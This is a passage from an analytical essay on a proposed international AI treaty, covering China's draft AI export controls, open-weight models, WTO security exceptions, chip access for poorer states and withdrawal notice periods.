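On 16 October 2026, China also proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported.

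A Chinese licensing office for AI exports could enforce a treaty's restrictions on non-parties. If China stayed outside the treaty, the same office could decide which countries received the technology that members withheld.

### Models that anyone can download

Trade rules cannot take back an open-weight model after its release. China's draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. This approach is realistic, but it leaves the most easily copied form of AI largely free to cross borders.

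The United States faces the same problem as an importer. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record's article on the report lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and said removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. A government can enforce those limits on its contractors, but it can hardly stop everyone else from downloading the models.

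States that can download models have less reason to join the draft treaty, but they still need chips to run them. A model with a trillion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of seven H100s. A laboratory in a state outside the treaty could therefore run it on a cluster too small for the treaty's register, though a national service for millions of users would need far more chips. The laboratory could also train the model further, and sixteen H100s would reach the treaty's limit for such training, 10²³ FLOP, in about 73 days.

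Parties can still control new releases by testing open-weight models before their developers publish them. A developer in a non-party state would face no such test, and its models would spread to parties and non-parties alike. Bringing the home states of the leading open-weight developers into the treaty therefore matters more than any download ban. Most of the best open-weight models come from China.

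### World trade law

A state outside the treaty that is refused chips could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on goods forbids most export bans and requires members to treat one another equally. An exception allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain situations, such as when the trade supplies armed forces or during an emergency in international relations.

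In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether a war or other emergency in international relations existed. In 2022, another panel rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling is not binding. China began a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. A government defending a chip ban today would run little risk of a final judgment, but the law is less favourable to it than the phrase "it considers" in the security exception suggests.

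Treaty parties could get better legal protection for the ban in two ways. The goods agreement has a separate exception for duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, which would cover the ban if a binding Security Council resolution required it. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, but they might both support it if they had joined the treaty. WTO members can also grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme against conflict diamonds whose members trade rough diamonds only with one another. However, a waiver usually needs consensus, and a non-party that expected to lose access to chips would object.

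Barrett and Dannenberg read past WTO rulings as more favourable to measures that many countries have agreed on than to measures one country imposes alone. This is another reason to define the ban in the treaty and apply it equally to every non-party. Cloud rental falls under a separate agreement on services, which has a similar security exception, so drafters should ask for a waiver that covers both agreements.

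### The charge that rich states are closing a market

Belfield expects critics to compare a chip agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but had no frontier AI rules when Belfield wrote in 2024, might resent losing access to them. The complaint is stronger if American companies keep selling AI services to countries that cannot buy the chips to build their own.

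The treaty can partly address this by giving members a dependable right to buy chips. The CWC bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that would impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers only a presumption that members can buy, and either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions. A country could therefore pass the required laws, admit inspectors and still be refused chips. A stronger clause would allow refusal only on published grounds, require written reasons within 30 days, and let the country appeal to someone other than the competitor that objected.

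The draft also lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If supply were short, the richest buyers would probably get most of the chips. Negotiators could reserve a share for poorer members at the average price, or pay to rent chips for those members' hospitals and universities.

An AI treaty could not offer the Montreal Protocol's other concession, a ten-year grace period. China's use of the main CFCs and halons almost doubled between 1986 and 1994, which the protocol could tolerate because poorer countries started from a low base. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. An AI treaty would have to offer money and access to chips, instead of extra time, to persuade poorer countries to join.

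### Joining, building up and leaving

A state could join the treaty, buy chips and equipment as a trusted member, and then leave. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The equipment rule in Article VI addresses this danger by requiring the council to assess the risk that the buyer will withdraw. Production limits would also keep any party from building a stockpile to use after it left. Scher and Thiergart concede that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement. A chip-making state that left would immediately become the second supplier in the payoff example.

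| Text | Notice a state must give before leaving |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after at least 4 years of membership |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| MIRI web text | 12 months, and removal of hardware |

MIRI's web text for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows a country to withdraw from the treaty only if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During the 12-month withdrawal period, the country must hand over its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it can still face the treaty's Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

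Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues for a shorter notice period for withdrawal. He considers a hypothetical non-party that is far behind, but obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

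The argument depends on where the limit is set. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to the compute that a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. A rival could reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP with only 1,000 H100s running for 12 days, and could install them in an existing building. On that reasoning, even four months would be too long. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. If chip tracking worked, members could predict the build-up and wait longer.

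Twelve months' notice protects the remaining members better than four, mainly because the departing state must also give up its hardware. A state that kept its largest data centres could pass the ban threshold within hours of the notice expiring, whether it had waited four months or twelve. But the web text would require the United States to give up nearly every AI data centre on its territory before leaving. Few governments would join on those terms, and Finke warns that states with too little room to leave become more likely to cheat instead.

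A compromise would keep the 12 months but limit the surrender to chips and equipment that the state had imported as a member. American nuclear cooperation agreements similarly let the United States demand the return of what it supplied if the buyer ends international safeguards. The remaining parties could deal with Finke's emergency by jointly suspending their own limits at short notice once inspectors or intelligence agencies had shown that an outsider was close to a prohibited run.

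The return rule would deter a state that depends on imports, such as a Gulf country with a large rented data centre. It would do much less to deter China, which could keep the chips it had made itself, or the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.
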